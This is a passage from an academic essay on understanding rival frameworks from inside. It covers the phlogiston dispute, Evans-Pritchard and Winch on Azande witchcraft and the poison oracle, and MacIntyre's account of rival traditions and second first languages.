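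This is some evidence that a person can learn to think in a framework without adopting it, but Kuhn judged his own fluency. No Aristotelian could correct him, and a mistaken reading might also have made the nonsense disappear. He also had little reason to adopt a physics that scientists had abandoned centuries earlier. In *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Chang recalls Kuhn saying that a historian's task was to get into a past scientist's head. Chang doubts that historians can do this without bringing their own concepts, since they cannot grow up in the community they study.

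### Chemists who knew both systems

The dispute over phlogiston is a better test because people on both sides were alive to correct each other. In the phlogiston theory, a metal is a compound of phlogiston and a base. When heated in air, it loses its phlogiston and turns into a powdery calx. Lavoisier held that the metal is a simple substance that combines with oxygen to form the calx.

Boantza (2008), in *The Phlogistic Role of Heat in the Chemical Revolution*, considers the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan, not Priestley, Lavoisier's greatest phlogistic rival. Kirwan's 1787 essay analysed Lavoisier's experiments in phlogistic terms (Boantza and Gal, *The 'absolute existence' of phlogiston*). Lavoisier's wife translated it into French, and Lavoisier and his colleagues added replies. William Nicholson translated the replies into English, and Kirwan answered them in a 1789 edition. Kirwan had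 given up phlogiston by 1792.

This is close to the exchange that Kuhn recommended, but it doesn't show that Kirwan worked in oxygen terms before he changed sides. He restated his rivals' results in his own language, which makes him a translator in the postscript's sense. His reasons for changing may also have had little to do with fluency, since he could understand a problem with his own theory without learning to think like Lavoisier. He had supposed that a calx could contain "fixed air" (carbon dioxide), but chemists could extract none unless the calx contained carbon as an impurity. Chang agrees with Kitcher that Kirwan's theory became convoluted over such results.

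The English chemist Henry Cavendish came closer to being bilingual. In 1784 he explained his experiments in both ways. He took hydrogen to be water with added phlogiston, and oxygen to be water deprived of it. If W stands for water and P for phlogiston, and we ignore the proportions, his account of what happens when the two gases explode together is:

(W + P) + (W − P) = 2W

The result is water, as Lavoisier also said. Cavendish noticed that the same reasoning applies when other things burn. Adding oxygen to a body means adding W − P, which is equivalent to removing its phlogiston and adding water. He concluded that experiments could hardly decide between the theories, and he kept phlogiston because it explained the phenomena at least as well. He understood Lavoisier's theory without being converted to it, and understanding it does not seem to have made him contemptuous of it.

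Cavendish's rule lets a chemist turn many reports of experiments from one system into the other. It is not the translation that Kuhn thought impossible, because it does not preserve the truth of every statement. For example, "iron is a simple substance" is true for Lavoisier and false for Cavendish.

Other chemists accepted most of Lavoisier's theory but kept some of the old language. Antoine Fourcroy was one of the assistants who joined Lavoisier for a weekly day of experiments after 1777. According to *Kuhn and the Chemical Revolution* (Blumenthal, 2013), these assistants did not publicly support the theory until after 1785. We can't tell what Fourcroy believed before then, but he had years of practice with the theory before he endorsed it. Even in 1788 he maintained that Lavoisier's "matter of heat", later called caloric, could only be phlogiston. James St John, who translated the new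 chemical nomenclature into English that year, thought the oxygen theory superior but wrote in his preface that what burning released was "still phlogiston". Both men resemble Kuhn's foreigners, who are persuaded of a theory but keep translating it back into their first language. Boantza and Gal instead think that such chemists kept the old language because they valued smells and colours as evidence about substances and feared that a chemistry based on weighing would ignore them.

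Some chemists combined the phlogiston and oxygen systems. Chang cites research by Douglas Allchin showing that many of them used oxygen to account for changes in weight and phlogiston to account for what we would now call energy. The geologist James Hutton also saw the theories as compatible, according to the SHiPS Resource Center, a teaching site on the history of science. Combining the systems seems to break Kuhn's rule that a bilingual must keep her vocabularies apart. But these chemists no longer expected phlogiston to explain changes in weight, so they had fewer conflicting expectations when they used both vocabularies.

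Chemists may have moved easily between the systems because the systems were never far apart. Klein (2014) argues against Chang that the late phlogistic theories and Lavoisier's did not belong to separate theoretical traditions. If Klein is right, Cavendish was comparing two theories within a single tradition, and we can learn less from his example about people whose frameworks differ more deeply.

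### Is learning a framework like learning a language?

Kindi accepts that theories can be incommensurable but argues that translation between them is still possible. It seems impossible only if a translator has to carry a fixed meaning unchanged from one language to another. She reads Kuhn as holding that words have no such fixed meaning, because people extend a word a little each time they apply it to a new case. Translating a scientific text is therefore like translating a joke. There is no general method, but someone fluent in both languages can find a good solution for the case at hand. Cavendish's rule could count as such a solution, since it works well for reporting experiments but badly for saying what things are made of.

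In *Kuhn on Translation*, Levine (2024) also argues that readers have misunderstood Kuhn's metaphor, and that a translator's duty is to create meaning, not transfer it. Both proposals give bilinguals a way to help people who have learned only one of the languages, but they also make success harder to judge. On Kindi's account, translators decide what problem a translation should solve, so they might be satisfied with a version that people who hold the rival framework would not recognise.

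Kuhn himself came to doubt the language metaphor. In *The Road Since Structure*, he called it "far too inclusive", because he was concerned with kind terms and not with language in general. People who differ over a framework may also disagree about more than the meanings of words. Kirwan took the red vapours given off in certain reactions as a sign of phlogiston. Claude-Louis Berthollet, an ally of Lavoisier's, replied that no fact showed phlogiston was present. Both men knew what "red vapours" meant, but they disagreed about whether the vapours were evidence of phlogiston.

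Learning to see the vapours as Kirwan did would probably take time in a laboratory with people who already saw them that way. Tresch's *On Going Native* compares Kuhn's account of learning from examples to the way people grow into a culture, and recommends going native as a method for anthropologists who study living cultures. Unlike Aristotle, the people they study can tell them when they have misunderstood.

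## Understanding Azande witchcraft from inside: Evans-Pritchard, Winch and their critics

The Azande live around the watershed between the Nile and the Congo. In the late 1920s the British anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard spent twenty months learning how they think about misfortune, with Azande there to correct him. The colonial government of the Sudan had hired him to survey the region, according to Eva Gillies's introduction to the abridged edition of his *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937). He describes a way of thinking that works well from day to day but, in his view, rests on a mistake. In *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), the British philosopher Peter Winch denied that Evans-Pritchard was entitled to call it a mistake, and philosophers and anthropologists argued about this for decades.

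### The second spear

For Azande, witchcraft is a power to harm other people that some men and women carry in their bodies. The chapter *The Notion of Witchcraft explains Unfortunate Events* gives the example of an old granary that collapses and injures the people sitting in its shade. Azande know that termites eat the supports, and that people sit under granaries to escape the heat. A European would call it a coincidence that the granary fell while people were sitting there. Azande ask why this granary fell while these people were under it, and they answer that somebody bewitched them.

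The Azande compare witchcraft to a second spear. When two hunters spear the same animal, the Azande say both killed it. If an elephant kills a man, they call the elephant the first spear and witchcraft the second.

As with "force" in Newtonian mechanics, a learner also needs cases where the word does not apply. If a pot cracks in the fire and the potter finds that he left a pebble in the clay, Azande don't blame witchcraft. A thief or an adulterer cannot plead that he was bewitched. Evans-Pritchard once heard a man say that witchcraft had made him lie, and everybody present laughed. Azande themselves disagree about some cases: a potter whose work breaks will usually blame witchcraft, while his neighbours may suspect poor workmanship.

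### Asking the poison oracle

To stop a witch, a victim has to find out who it is. He puts names to an oracle, choosing people he is on bad terms with, according to Evans-Pritchard's *Witchcraft* (1935). The most authoritative oracle uses *benge*, which the Pitt Rivers Museum's *Consulting the Zande benge oracle* describes as a strychnine-type poison from a creeper. According to another of the museum's captions, people consulted this oracle away from their homes, often at the edge of the fields, for secrecy and to avoid witchcraft.

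An operator gives the poison to a chicken while a questioner addresses the poison and says what the bird's death would mean. They then repeat the question with a second bird and reverse the meanings. Winch takes from Evans-Pritchard the case of a man who asks whether Prince Ndoruma put bad medicine in the roof of his hut:

| First bird | Second bird | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dies: Ndoruma did it | Survives: the first answer was true | Confirmed yes |
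| Survives: Ndoruma did not do it | Dies: the first answer was true | Confirmed no |
| Dies | Dies | Contradiction |
| Survives | Survives | Contradiction |

A valid verdict therefore needs one death and one survival. If each bird died at random with probability *p*, this would happen with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than a half, so at least half of all consultations would end in contradiction. Winch notes that contradictions were common.

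Azande had several explanations for the oracle's failures. The poison might be bad, witchcraft might have interfered, or the question might have no straight answer, like "Have you stopped beating your wife?" A man who had slept with his wife the day before would also spoil the oracle. Men didn't admit to this before a consultation, but people readily suspected others of it when the oracle failed.

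Azande could give the same explanations when a confirmed verdict turned out wrong, and many verdicts were never tested. If the oracle warned a man against a journey, he stayed at home and never learned what would have happened. Evans-Pritchard thought that any argument against the oracle would seem to support the oracle once someone had put the argument in Zande terms. Azande did doubt particular witch-doctors and medicines, but they expressed these doubts in terms of witchcraft and magic too.

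### Living by the oracle

Evans-Pritchard recalls in the 1937 book that he kept a supply of the poison for his household and neighbours, and they settled their affairs by its verdicts. He found this as satisfactory a way of running his home as any other he knew. An oracle can settle a household's arguments whether or not its answers are true, so we can infer little about his beliefs from his satisfaction. But he could hardly have used it without knowing what to ask and how to read a doubtful result.

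A Zande boy stubbed his toe on a tree stump, and when the cut festered he blamed witchcraft. Evans-Pritchard told him that he had been careless and that the stump had grown there naturally. The boy agreed about the stump. But he had been watching for stumps, as every Zande does, and cuts normally heal quickly, so he thought witchcraft explained why he had missed this one and why the cut had festered. After a while, Evans-Pritchard writes, he "learnt the idiom of their thought" and began to explain misfortunes by witchcraft as readily as Azande did.

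If this is right, Evans-Pritchard made new judgments, as fluency requires, rather than only reporting Zande conclusions or repeating Zande arguments. The evidence is mostly his own word. It is still better than Kuhn's evidence that he understood Aristotle, because a mistake about witchcraft would have puzzled or amused the Azande around Evans-Pritchard.

Evans-Pritchard's fluency in everyday Zande judgments may not extend to the system he built from them. He admitted that no Zande could have analysed the doctrines as he did, and that Azande became hesitant when he asked how witchcraft kills. The anthropologist Peter Geschiere, who reread the book after fifty-five years, contrasts its picture of an orderly "explanatory system" with the uncertainty and disorder that recent studies of witchcraft emphasise. Evans-Pritchard was writing when anthropologists wanted to show Western readers that other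 cultures were coherent.

Evans-Pritchard's own beliefs are harder to establish. *Evans-Pritchard and the Witch* (Beach Combing, 2017) reprints his account of the only time he saw "witchcraft on its path". Walking behind his hut around midnight, he noticed a bright light moving towards the homestead of a man called Tupoi. The next morning he heard that somebody there had died, which for Azande explained the light. He later supposed that it might have been someone carrying a handful of burning grass.

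While Evans-Pritchard lived among the Azande, he came to react to misfortunes as they did, and he had to make an effort to return to what he considered reason. In a later essay on his fieldwork, he wrote that he had always rejected witchcraft in his own culture but had accepted it in theirs, and in a way believed it. He thought that people who have to act as if they believe something end up at least half believing it, a process that Tanya Luhrmann later studied among English magicians. Cohen's distinction between accepting a claim and believing it may therefore be harder to maintain in daily life than in a jury room. Yet Evans-Pritchard was not converted, and his chapter on the granary begins, "Witches, as the Azande conceive them, clearly cannot exist."

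### One witch or a whole clan

Azande hold that a son inherits witchcraft from his father. After a suspect died, his family might have his body opened to see whether his intestines contained "witchcraft substance", often hoping to clear the family's name. Members of a Zande clan trace their descent through men to a common ancestor.

If a man can only inherit the substance from his father, an examination that finds it in one man shows that the founder of his clan had it. If sons always inherit it, every man descended from the founder has it too. A negative result also applies to the whole clan, since a man without the substance must have had a father without it. One positive and one negative result in the same clan would then prove both that all its men are witches and that none of them is.

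Evans-Pritchard reported that Azande saw the sense of this argument but did not accept the conclusion. A man with a proven witch among his relatives could say that the witch was illegitimate. This might clear him, but as Winch points out, it does not remove the general contradiction. Evans-Pritchard thought Azande did not pursue the contradiction because they had no theoretical interest in it and never had to confront it when they used the idea of witchcraft. His 1935 paper supports this. People asked an oracle whether a man's witchcraft was making a particular person ill at the time. They did not ask whether he was a witch, because anyone might be one and it did not matter as long as he left his neighbours alone.

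Winch accepted this description but denied that it shows Europeans to be more rational about witchcraft. He borrowed Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of people who play a game until somebody points out that whoever starts can always win by a simple trick. The players cannot go on as before once they know this, but Azande who heard about the contradiction did. Winch inferred that their ideas about witchcraft "do not constitute a theoretical system" for understanding the world in a nearly scientific way. He concluded that the European "obsessed with pressing Zande thought where it would not naturally go" is the one who misunderstands.

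The inference is not conclusive, because people sometimes live with contradictions in theories too. But Winch is right that to be fluent in Zande thought, a learner has to know which conclusions Azande do not draw. A visitor who declared a whole clan witches after one post-mortem would be reasoning correctly from what Azande had told him, but no Zande would take him for one of their own. Cohen's notion of acceptance is a poor guide here, because under it a person must accept whatever she sees follows from her premises.

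Some relativists went further than Winch. French (2011), in *Partial Structures and the Logic of Azande*, describes how they concluded that even logic varies between cultures, because the Azande seemed to violate the principle that a statement and its denial cannot both be true. Their use of the poison oracle is evidence against this view, since they gave the poison to a second bird to catch contradictions and looked for the cause when they found one.

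### Winch on reality

Winch and Evans-Pritchard agreed that beliefs must be checkable against something independent of the believer. Without such a check, Winch wrote, we would be left with "an extreme Protagoran relativism", the view that whatever a person believes is true for that person. Lukes quotes this remark in *Synopsis of Winch*, and critics who call Winch a relativist have to account for it.

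But Winch denied that only science has such a check. In the Book of Job, God rebukes Job for losing sight of God's reality. That reality does not depend on what anyone thinks, yet no experiment could correct Job's mistake. Winch argued that we have to look at how religious people use the concept of God to understand what God's reality means.

Winch made a similar point about physics. Someone with no scientific training who watched an advanced experiment could not report the results in terms relevant to the hypothesis. Physicists can test a hypothesis against reality because they already share methods and ways of describing what they observe. Winch concluded that nobody can take the phrase "agreement with reality" out of scientific practice and use it to rank science above magic. If the phrase keeps its scientific meaning, the ranking assumes what it is supposed to prove, and Evans-Pritchard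 gave it no other meaning.

Winch illustrated this with a parody. Evans-Pritchard had written that Azande are "immersed in a sea of mystical notions" so coherent that experience seems to justify them. Winch changed a few words so that Europeans were immersed in scientific notions instead, and a Zande could not shake their scepticism about the oracle. Evans-Pritchard would have wanted to add that the European is right and the Zande wrong, but Winch thought this addition illegitimate.

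The parody shows that both ways of thinking can explain away objections, but not that both are equally exposed to them. Evans-Pritchard took a sample of the poison to England, where chemists found that it acted much like strychnine. A chemist who thinks the birds' deaths have nothing to do with the question put to the oracle can check by repeatedly giving birds the poison without asking anything. Azande, as Evans-Pritchard describes them, had no interest in what would happen if no question were asked and thought that trying it would waste good poison. This supports Winch's claim that they did not treat the oracle's verdicts as hypotheses, but it also means that they never ran a test that could have produced evidence against those verdicts.

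### MacIntyre's criticism

Alasdair MacIntyre, who later developed a theory of how rival traditions come to understand each other, had criticised Winch's earlier work in two papers from the early 1960s. He argued that nobody can explain why a society regards certain standards as rational without asking whether those standards are rational, and that an observer has to use her own standards to answer.

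MacIntyre's Zande example was the belief that certain rites protect the common welfare. If disaster followed the rites, Azande said that somebody present had had evil thoughts. MacIntyre observed that a disaster would refute the belief if the rites had been performed correctly and nobody present had had evil thoughts. But since nobody could rule out evil thoughts, Azande never had to admit that this had happened. He thought the belief could count as rational only where people had no science or technology from which to learn what makes a method effective.

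Winch replied that MacIntyre had not said whose idea of rationality he meant. People could make a similar argument in any language that has a comparable concept, so the argument gives European standards no special place. Azande also distinguish magic from technical skill, which is a reason not to see their rites as failed technology. Even in English, "what made Jack get married" and "what made the aeroplane crash" refer to different kinds of influence. Winch suggested that the rites "express an attitude to contingencies", by which people acknowledge that their crops may fail and find a way to carry on. He compared the rites with Christian prayers of petition, though he did not think they were alike in every respect.

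Mounce (1973), in a reply that shares Winch's title, argues that Winch shows only that Zande magic may have its own concept of reality, not that it does. Some of Evans-Pritchard's evidence also fits Winch's suggestion badly, because it shows that the Azande wanted results, whatever else their magic expressed. He found that victims of witchcraft were annoyed rather than awed, and that they looked for the witch mainly when they could still stop him. If game was scarce at the height of the hunting season, they looked for the witches because finding them might improve the hunt, but at the end of the season nobody bothered.

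### Horton and Lukes

The anthropologist Robin Horton argued in 1967 that traditional African thought serves many of the same purposes as scientific theory. In his view, people refer to gods and witches, as physicists refer to atoms, to explain what common sense leaves unexplained. Witchcraft, for example, explains why the termite-damaged granary fell just when people were sitting in its shade. Horton thought the main difference from science was how aware people were of alternatives to their own theory. *Understanding in Philosophical Anthropology* (1970) takes from him the term "secondary elaborations" for the explanations people offer when events go against a general belief, such as blaming a failed oracle on a broken taboo.

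Horton's and Winch's accounts of what Azande are doing should lead a learner to expect different things. If magic is meant to work, as Horton holds, Azande should want to know why it has failed, and they did want to know when the oracle failed. Revenge fits Winch's account better. Under colonial rule, a bereaved family made magic against the unknown witch, and when someone else in the neighbourhood died, the oracles confirmed that the magic had killed him. His relatives then made magic in turn. Evans-Pritchard remarks that everyone had the satisfaction of avenging their kin and nobody was worse off.

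In his essay "Some Problems about Rationality", the British social theorist Steven Lukes tried to separate the criteria of rationality that depend on context from those that are universal. In a passage quoted by the essayist Heller, he maintains that the context-dependent criteria are "parasitic" on the universal ones. If a people did not distinguish truth from falsehood, or did not treat a statement and its denial as incompatible, we could not work out what they believed. Winch had already conceded part of this when he wrote that any form of rationality must meet formal requirements centred on consistency, but that we cannot tell from these requirements what counts as consistency in a particular practice. The Azande illustrate both points, since they rejected a verdict when both birds died but did not pursue the argument about the clan.

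Overing, in *Introduction*, dates the wider British debate on rationality from 1970, when Bryan Wilson published a collection of essays focused on Winch's article. Much of this debate concerned relativism about truth, but whether outsiders can understand Azande from inside does not depend on its outcome. Lukes's argument helps explain how they can, because Evans-Pritchard could not have learned to consult the oracle unless he and his teachers both treated yes and no as incompatible answers. MacIntyre's claim that observers must judge by their own standards is about what they may say after they have understood. Evans-Pritchard, for example, learned to apply the idea of witchcraft and still denied that witches exist.

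Evans-Pritchard could have based his denial that witches exist partly on a standard the Azande shared. They expected a sick man to improve if the witch withdrew his witchcraft, and both Azande and Europeans can observe whether sick people improve.

Other objections do bear on understanding. If Horton or Mounce is right about magic, someone who learned about it from Winch's essay would misjudge what Azande were trying to do. Winch relied on Evans-Pritchard's book, and no Zande was there to correct him. MacIntyre raised a more basic difficulty, using an Australian Aboriginal custom in which a man carries a stick or stone that he treats as his soul. If he loses it, he anoints himself as people anoint the dead. MacIntyre could state the rules for using this concept of a soul but found the concept incoherent. If he was right, there was nothing more to understand. Winch compared the man to a lover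 who carries a lock of his beloved's hair, loses it and asks her to forgive him. The comparison makes the custom less strange to a European reader, but only the people who practised it could have told Winch whether he had understood it.

Sharrock's *Perennial arguments about intelligibility and rationality* defends Winch, arguing that such misunderstandings come from mistaken ideas about the observer's own culture rather than from anything opaque in Zande life. Winch wanted observers to extend their own ways of thinking to make room for the Zande category of magic. He did not ask them to see things as Azande do, which he thought might be impossible.

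## MacIntyre on rival traditions and the second first language

MacIntyre came to ask more of observers than Winch did. He argued that a person can learn a rival way of thinking as a second first language, and that what she learns may give her a good reason to adopt it in place of her own. He began developing this theory in *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative and the Philosophy of Science* (1977) and set it out more fully in *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) and *Three Rival Versions of Moral Enquiry* (1990).

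### Traditions and their crises

A tradition of enquiry, in MacIntyre's sense, is an argument that a community carries on over generations. Grant explains in *Thomist or Relativist?* that its members share both the commitments they use to justify particular claims and some unsolved problems. The 1988 book follows four such traditions: the Aristotelian, the Augustinian, the Scottish blend of Calvinism and Aristotle, and liberalism. Liberals set out to replace tradition with universal principles of reason. MacIntyre thinks they ended up with a tradition of their own, because they never finished arguing about what the principles were.

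MacIntyre agrees with Winch that all reasoning must respect formal rules such as non-contradiction, and that these rules settle very little. To decide whether a law is just, people need the more substantial standards of some tradition. They have no standards outside all traditions for comparing one with another.

The idea of an epistemological crisis comes from ordinary life. A man who believes that his employers and colleagues value him is suddenly fired. Remarks he took for praise may have meant something else. He needs to understand these people better, but also to know how he misread them for so long, because otherwise he has little reason to trust his new reading.

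A tradition is in crisis when its members recognise, by their own standards, problems that they repeatedly fail to solve. An outsider's objection does not create a crisis unless members find it compelling. Nor does a difficult problem alone, since every tradition has some. In *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, Lutz (2019) says MacIntyre requires members who want to resolve a crisis to solve the problems, explain why their earlier beliefs were open to this kind of failure, and show how the solution and the explanation fit into the longer history of their tradition.

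MacIntyre read Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* as describing moments when scientists question everything at once, which would leave them no reasons for choosing a new theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* traces his alternative to the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, who held that a better theory explains both why its predecessor seemed promising and why it failed. MacIntyre also said more than Kuhn did in his later work about what would count as a good reason to change theories when the two sides do not share standards.

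### Learning as a child learns

Most people learn a second language by matching its sentences to sentences in their first language. A traveller who wants a taxi from the station to a hotel can manage this way, because she only needs to understand enough to get there. *One True Life*, a study of Stoics and early Christians quoted in *A second "first language"* (2023), calls the phrases she uses "tokens". It concludes that people learn traditions "as second first languages or not at all."

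Someone with a second first language understands it without translating. Cooper (2015) writes in *MacIntyre's Theory of Translation and Enquiry* that MacIntyre compares someone learning such a language to an anthropologist living in a new culture, and to an adult who becomes "a child all over again". A child has no earlier language to translate from, so she learns what people say together with what they do. Kuhn's physics student also learned her new words from examples, but she could do so in a lecture room. MacIntyre's learner has to take some part in the life of the community, or at least understand its beliefs and customs up close.

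MacIntyre's test of competence is "knowing how to go on and go further". A learner of English might read in a phrasebook that coffee can be cold, but no list of matched sentences could prepare her to do what a competent speaker does. A competent speaker understands "a cold reply" the first time she hears it, and may go on to call a piece of music cold and be understood. Fluency in a framework requires the same ability. Cooper thinks there is no sharp line between phrasebook competence and fluency, since learners usually start with set phrases and fluent speakers never stop using them.

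### Finding what cannot be translated

*More about MacIntyre* (Corfield, 2006) describes an example from a 1985 lecture in which MacIntyre imagined a person living in Ireland around 1700 who belongs to both the Irish and the English communities. Irish speakers use the name *Doire Colmcille*, St Columba's oak grove, for a place that they believe has kept its identity since 546. English speakers call it Londonderry, the name of a seventeenth-century settlement, and in using that name they treat the settlement as legitimate. The English say that settlers acquired land that had belonged to nobody. In the Irish view, land that belonged to nobody could never become private property, so the settlers had seized it.

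MacIntyre thinks that only someone with two first languages can tell what is untranslatable. A person with one first language finds either a translation that satisfies him or a sentence that seems to make no sense, and he doesn't learn from either what he is unable to say. For example, a mapmaker who knew only English would probably write "Londonderry" for *Doire Colmcille* and think he had translated it, since both names refer to the same place. To see what is missing, he would have to know how an Irish speaker uses the name and that English has no name used the same way.

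MacIntyre's claim is a little too strong. Kuhn suspected he was misreading Aristotle well before he could read him fluently, because the passages looked like nonsense. A person with one first language can have good grounds to suspect a gap, but he needs a bilingual to tell him whether it is real and where it lies.

The philosopher John Haldane doubted that MacIntyre could say where one culture ends and another begins. MacIntyre's criterion was roughly that a culture is distinct from ours if we have to learn its words as we learn a second language. Haldane thought this invited Davidson's objection again. MacIntyre replied that each language has its own standards for what makes sense and what counts as a good translation, so a translation that satisfies English speakers may be unacceptable to Irish speakers. Cooper finds this reply inadequate, because we could not recognise another language's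 standards as standards unless they overlapped with ours.

Cooper offers a better defence by reading MacIntyre's "untranslatable" as "untranslatable at a particular time". People who know both languages can notice what only one of them can express, and can sometimes invent a way to say it in the other. This defence does not quite answer Haldane's question about boundaries. Peña (2019) raises that question again in *Alasdair Agonistes* by comparing the division of intellectual history into traditions with the classification of living things, both of which depend on the classifier's scheme.

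### When changing sides is rational

Suppose that a tradition is in crisis and that some of its members have learned a rival tradition from inside. They understand the rival as its own members do, and they can see their home tradition from its point of view. Grant sets out the conditions under which MacIntyre thinks they are justified in converting:

1. The rival gives them the means to see why their own tradition was limited in a way that produced problems it could not solve.
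2. The rival overcomes those problems, either because it has better concepts or because it does without the mistaken assumptions that produced them.
3. The rival is not in an epistemological crisis of its own.

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* MacIntyre adds that the explanation of the failure must convince members of the home tradition by their own standards, the same ones by which they found that they were in trouble. The rival's solution does not have to continue the home tradition's history. If it did, the members would be repairing their tradition and would have no need to leave it.

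MacIntyre wants an explanation of why a tradition broke down at just the points where it did and in the way it did. Almost every framework has some explanation of why its opponents go wrong, but many of these are too general to meet his demand. Wee's vaccine-sceptic may say that scientists are covering up the truth, but she could say this whatever the scientists found.

His example from physics is Galileo, who reinterpreted questions that late medieval physicists had found insoluble. The problem of the thrown stone illustrates the conditions. Aristotle held that a body in forced motion needs something in contact with it to keep it moving, so he supposed that air pushes the stone along after it leaves the hand. In the fourteenth century Jean Buridan, a philosopher in Paris, objected that a spinning top keeps turning without leaving its place, so air cannot be pushing it from behind. He proposed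 that the thrower gives the stone an "impetus" that carries it. This supplied the mover that Aristotle's physics required, but physicists disagreed about what impetus was and whether it faded by itself or only when something resisted it.

Galileo largely gave up the assumption that steady motion needs a cause, and Newton gave it up completely. Under Newton's first law, the question of what keeps the stone moving disappears. Newton's physics also explains why the question had seemed so natural and proved so hard. Friction and air slow down everything that people push or throw, so motion appears to need a constant cause, and physicists were looking for one that did not exist. An impetus theorist could follow this explanation without first becoming a Newtonian, because he already believed that air resists a moving stone.

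The requirement that the rival not be in crisis is harder to apply. Newton's inability to explain attraction was a serious failure by the standards of many Aristotelians, but it was not a crisis by his own standards, which are the ones that count under MacIntyre's definition. An Aristotelian who accepts this has agreed to drop one of his own standards, and the conditions give him no reason to drop that one and keep the rest.

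The example is also an uncertain case of conversion. Galileo learned the old physics as a student and worked on its problems, so we could equally say that he repaired his tradition from inside. The same doubt can arise in simpler cases. Suppose Ana's models have repeatedly failed to predict how dams affect fish, and Ben's elders explain that the fish spawn in side channels, which dry out below a dam and which nobody surveys. Their explanation meets her standards, since she can check it by counting fish in the channels. If she adds the side channels to her survey, she has learned something from Ben's framework and is still a hydrologist. She would have grounds for adopting Ben's trust in memory only if careful surveys kept failing where the elders' memories succeeded, and she could see why.

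### Where the bilingual stands

According to Grant, a bilingual can judge between two traditions by using the standards of each in turn. She uses those of her home tradition to identify a problem and those of the rival to explain and overcome it. She therefore does not have to judge from one tradition alone, which would be biased, or from neither, which MacIntyre thinks impossible. MacIntyre adds that the explanation must also convince her by the standards she started with, so meeting the rival's own standards is not enough.

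The conditions have these consequences for someone who has learned both traditions:

| Home tradition | Rival tradition | What the learner has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| In crisis | Sound, solves the problem and explains the failure | Convert |
| In crisis | Sound, but cannot explain the failure | Keep looking |
| In crisis | Also in crisis | Keep looking, or build something new from both |
| Sound | Sound | Stay |
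| Sound | In crisis | Stay, though the rival's members may have reason to convert |

So learning a rival tradition does not by itself give anyone a reason to adopt it. Two healthy traditions can disagree indefinitely, with fluent and reasonable people on both sides. MacIntyre also denied that traditions often fail in the way his conditions require. Some may never reach a crisis by their own standards, however badly they serve their members, because those members have an explanation for every disappointment. MacIntyre had complained, for example, that the Azande could always blame a failed rite on somebody's evil thoughts.

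Aquinas is MacIntyre's main example of someone at home in two traditions. In the thirteenth century, scholars in Paris were trying to reconcile the newly translated works of Aristotle with a theology that came from Augustine. As MacIntyre tells the story in *Three Rival Versions of Moral Enquiry*, Aristotle's followers could not describe a person who knows what is good and wilfully turns away from it, because Aristotle had no concept of the will. Augustine's followers could, but they had trouble fitting Aristotle's sciences into their scheme of knowledge. Aquinas had learned to think in both ways. Judging from both traditions and abandoning neither, he built a framework in which both sides could state their problems and in which, MacIntyre argues, many of those problems could be solved.

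The American scholar of religion Jeffrey Stout drew a different lesson from Aquinas. In *Ethics after Babel* (1988) he called Aquinas a *bricoleur*, someone who makes a new thing out of whatever is at hand, and listed Stoic, Jewish and Islamic sources among his materials. Stout thought modern people reason about morality in much the same way and often do it well. If so, few of them have a single home tradition whose crisis could give them a reason to leave, and MacIntyre's conditions describe an unusual situation. Stout seems right about most modern disagreements, but his point is weaker where a community trains its members to weigh evidence in one way, as hydrologists do.

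Aquinas's success did not persuade his contemporaries either. Lutz recounts that church authorities in Paris and Oxford condemned a number of Aristotelian teachings in 1277, including some of Aquinas's, and that later scholars mostly took their questions from his critics Duns Scotus and William of Ockham. This means we can't use MacIntyre's theory to predict who will convert, but it doesn't refute the theory, which concerns what people have reason to do. MacIntyre, who became a Thomist, regarded the victory of Scotus and Ockham as a decline, while a follower of Scotus would presumably regard it as progress.

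### The relativist's challenge

If each tradition has its own standards of reasoning, it may seem that nobody can have a good reason to prefer one tradition to another. Trenery (2014), in *Alasdair MacIntyre, George Lindbeck and the Nature of Tradition*, distinguishes two forms of this challenge. The relativist says that rival claims to truth cannot be compared, because each tradition can justify its claims only by its own standards. The perspectivist says that rival traditions should give up claiming truth and regard themselves as complementary ways of seeing the same world.

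MacIntyre argues against the relativist that traditions sometimes fall into crisis, failing by their own standards, and that their members sometimes recognise that a rival has done better. If every tradition could always justify itself by its own standards, the relativist would be right. This argument answers the claim that traditions can never be compared, but it does not refute the relativist's conclusion where neither tradition is in crisis, which on MacIntyre's own view is most of the time.

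It is also less clear that a tradition that wins by his conditions is closer to the truth. Cooper argues that the 1985 lecture gives little reason to think so, because it compares traditions with one another and hardly mentions the things they are about. Haldane had a similar worry about the 1988 book, where MacIntyre writes that a mind is adequate to its objects insofar as its expectations "are not liable to disappointment". Grant replies that MacIntyre offered this as a way of telling whether beliefs are true, not as a definition of truth. MacIntyre certainly meant to be a realist. He claimed only that the winner is the best account so far, which may still be wrong.

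People who live between two traditions may find relativism more attractive than either tradition. MacIntyre admitted in 1985 that some version of relativism can be a rational response for someone who belongs fully to two communities and has to choose between them. Chopra (2016) recognises himself in this description in *Alasdair MacIntyre On Relativism And The Immigrant*. As a bilingual immigrant, he is drawn to relativist views in many parts of philosophy, and he concedes that argument is not the only cause. This is one person's account of himself and so weak evidence, but it suggests that fluency in two frameworks might weaken a person's confidence in both, even if neither is in crisis.

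MacIntyre's reply to the perspectivist creates a difficulty for his own account of the bilingual person. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* he argues that nobody can move freely among traditions as if they were viewpoints, because adopting a tradition's standpoint means committing oneself to its view of what is true. Someone who withholds that commitment can only pretend to adopt the standpoint. Yet a person deciding whether to convert has to understand the rival tradition from inside before she is committed to it, or she would convert before she had reasons to. Elsewhere MacIntyre allows for this, saying that a person can enter a standpoint she does not hold by an act of imagination. Cohen's distinction between acceptance and belief helps to make sense of this, since she can accept the rival's premises without believing them. But as Evans-Pritchard found, that can be hard to keep up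 while living among people who do believe them.

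## Cooperation with partial fluency: trading zones, pidgins and interactional expertise

MacIntyre's bilingual has to understand two traditions from inside, but people often work with those who hold another framework without learning it that well. In *Image and Logic* (1997), the American historian of physics Peter Galison studied how they manage this. Theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in twentieth-century physics had separate journals and conferences, and they often disagreed about what exists and how to show it. They did physics together even though, by Kuhn's criteria, they were distinct communities with incommensurable beliefs.

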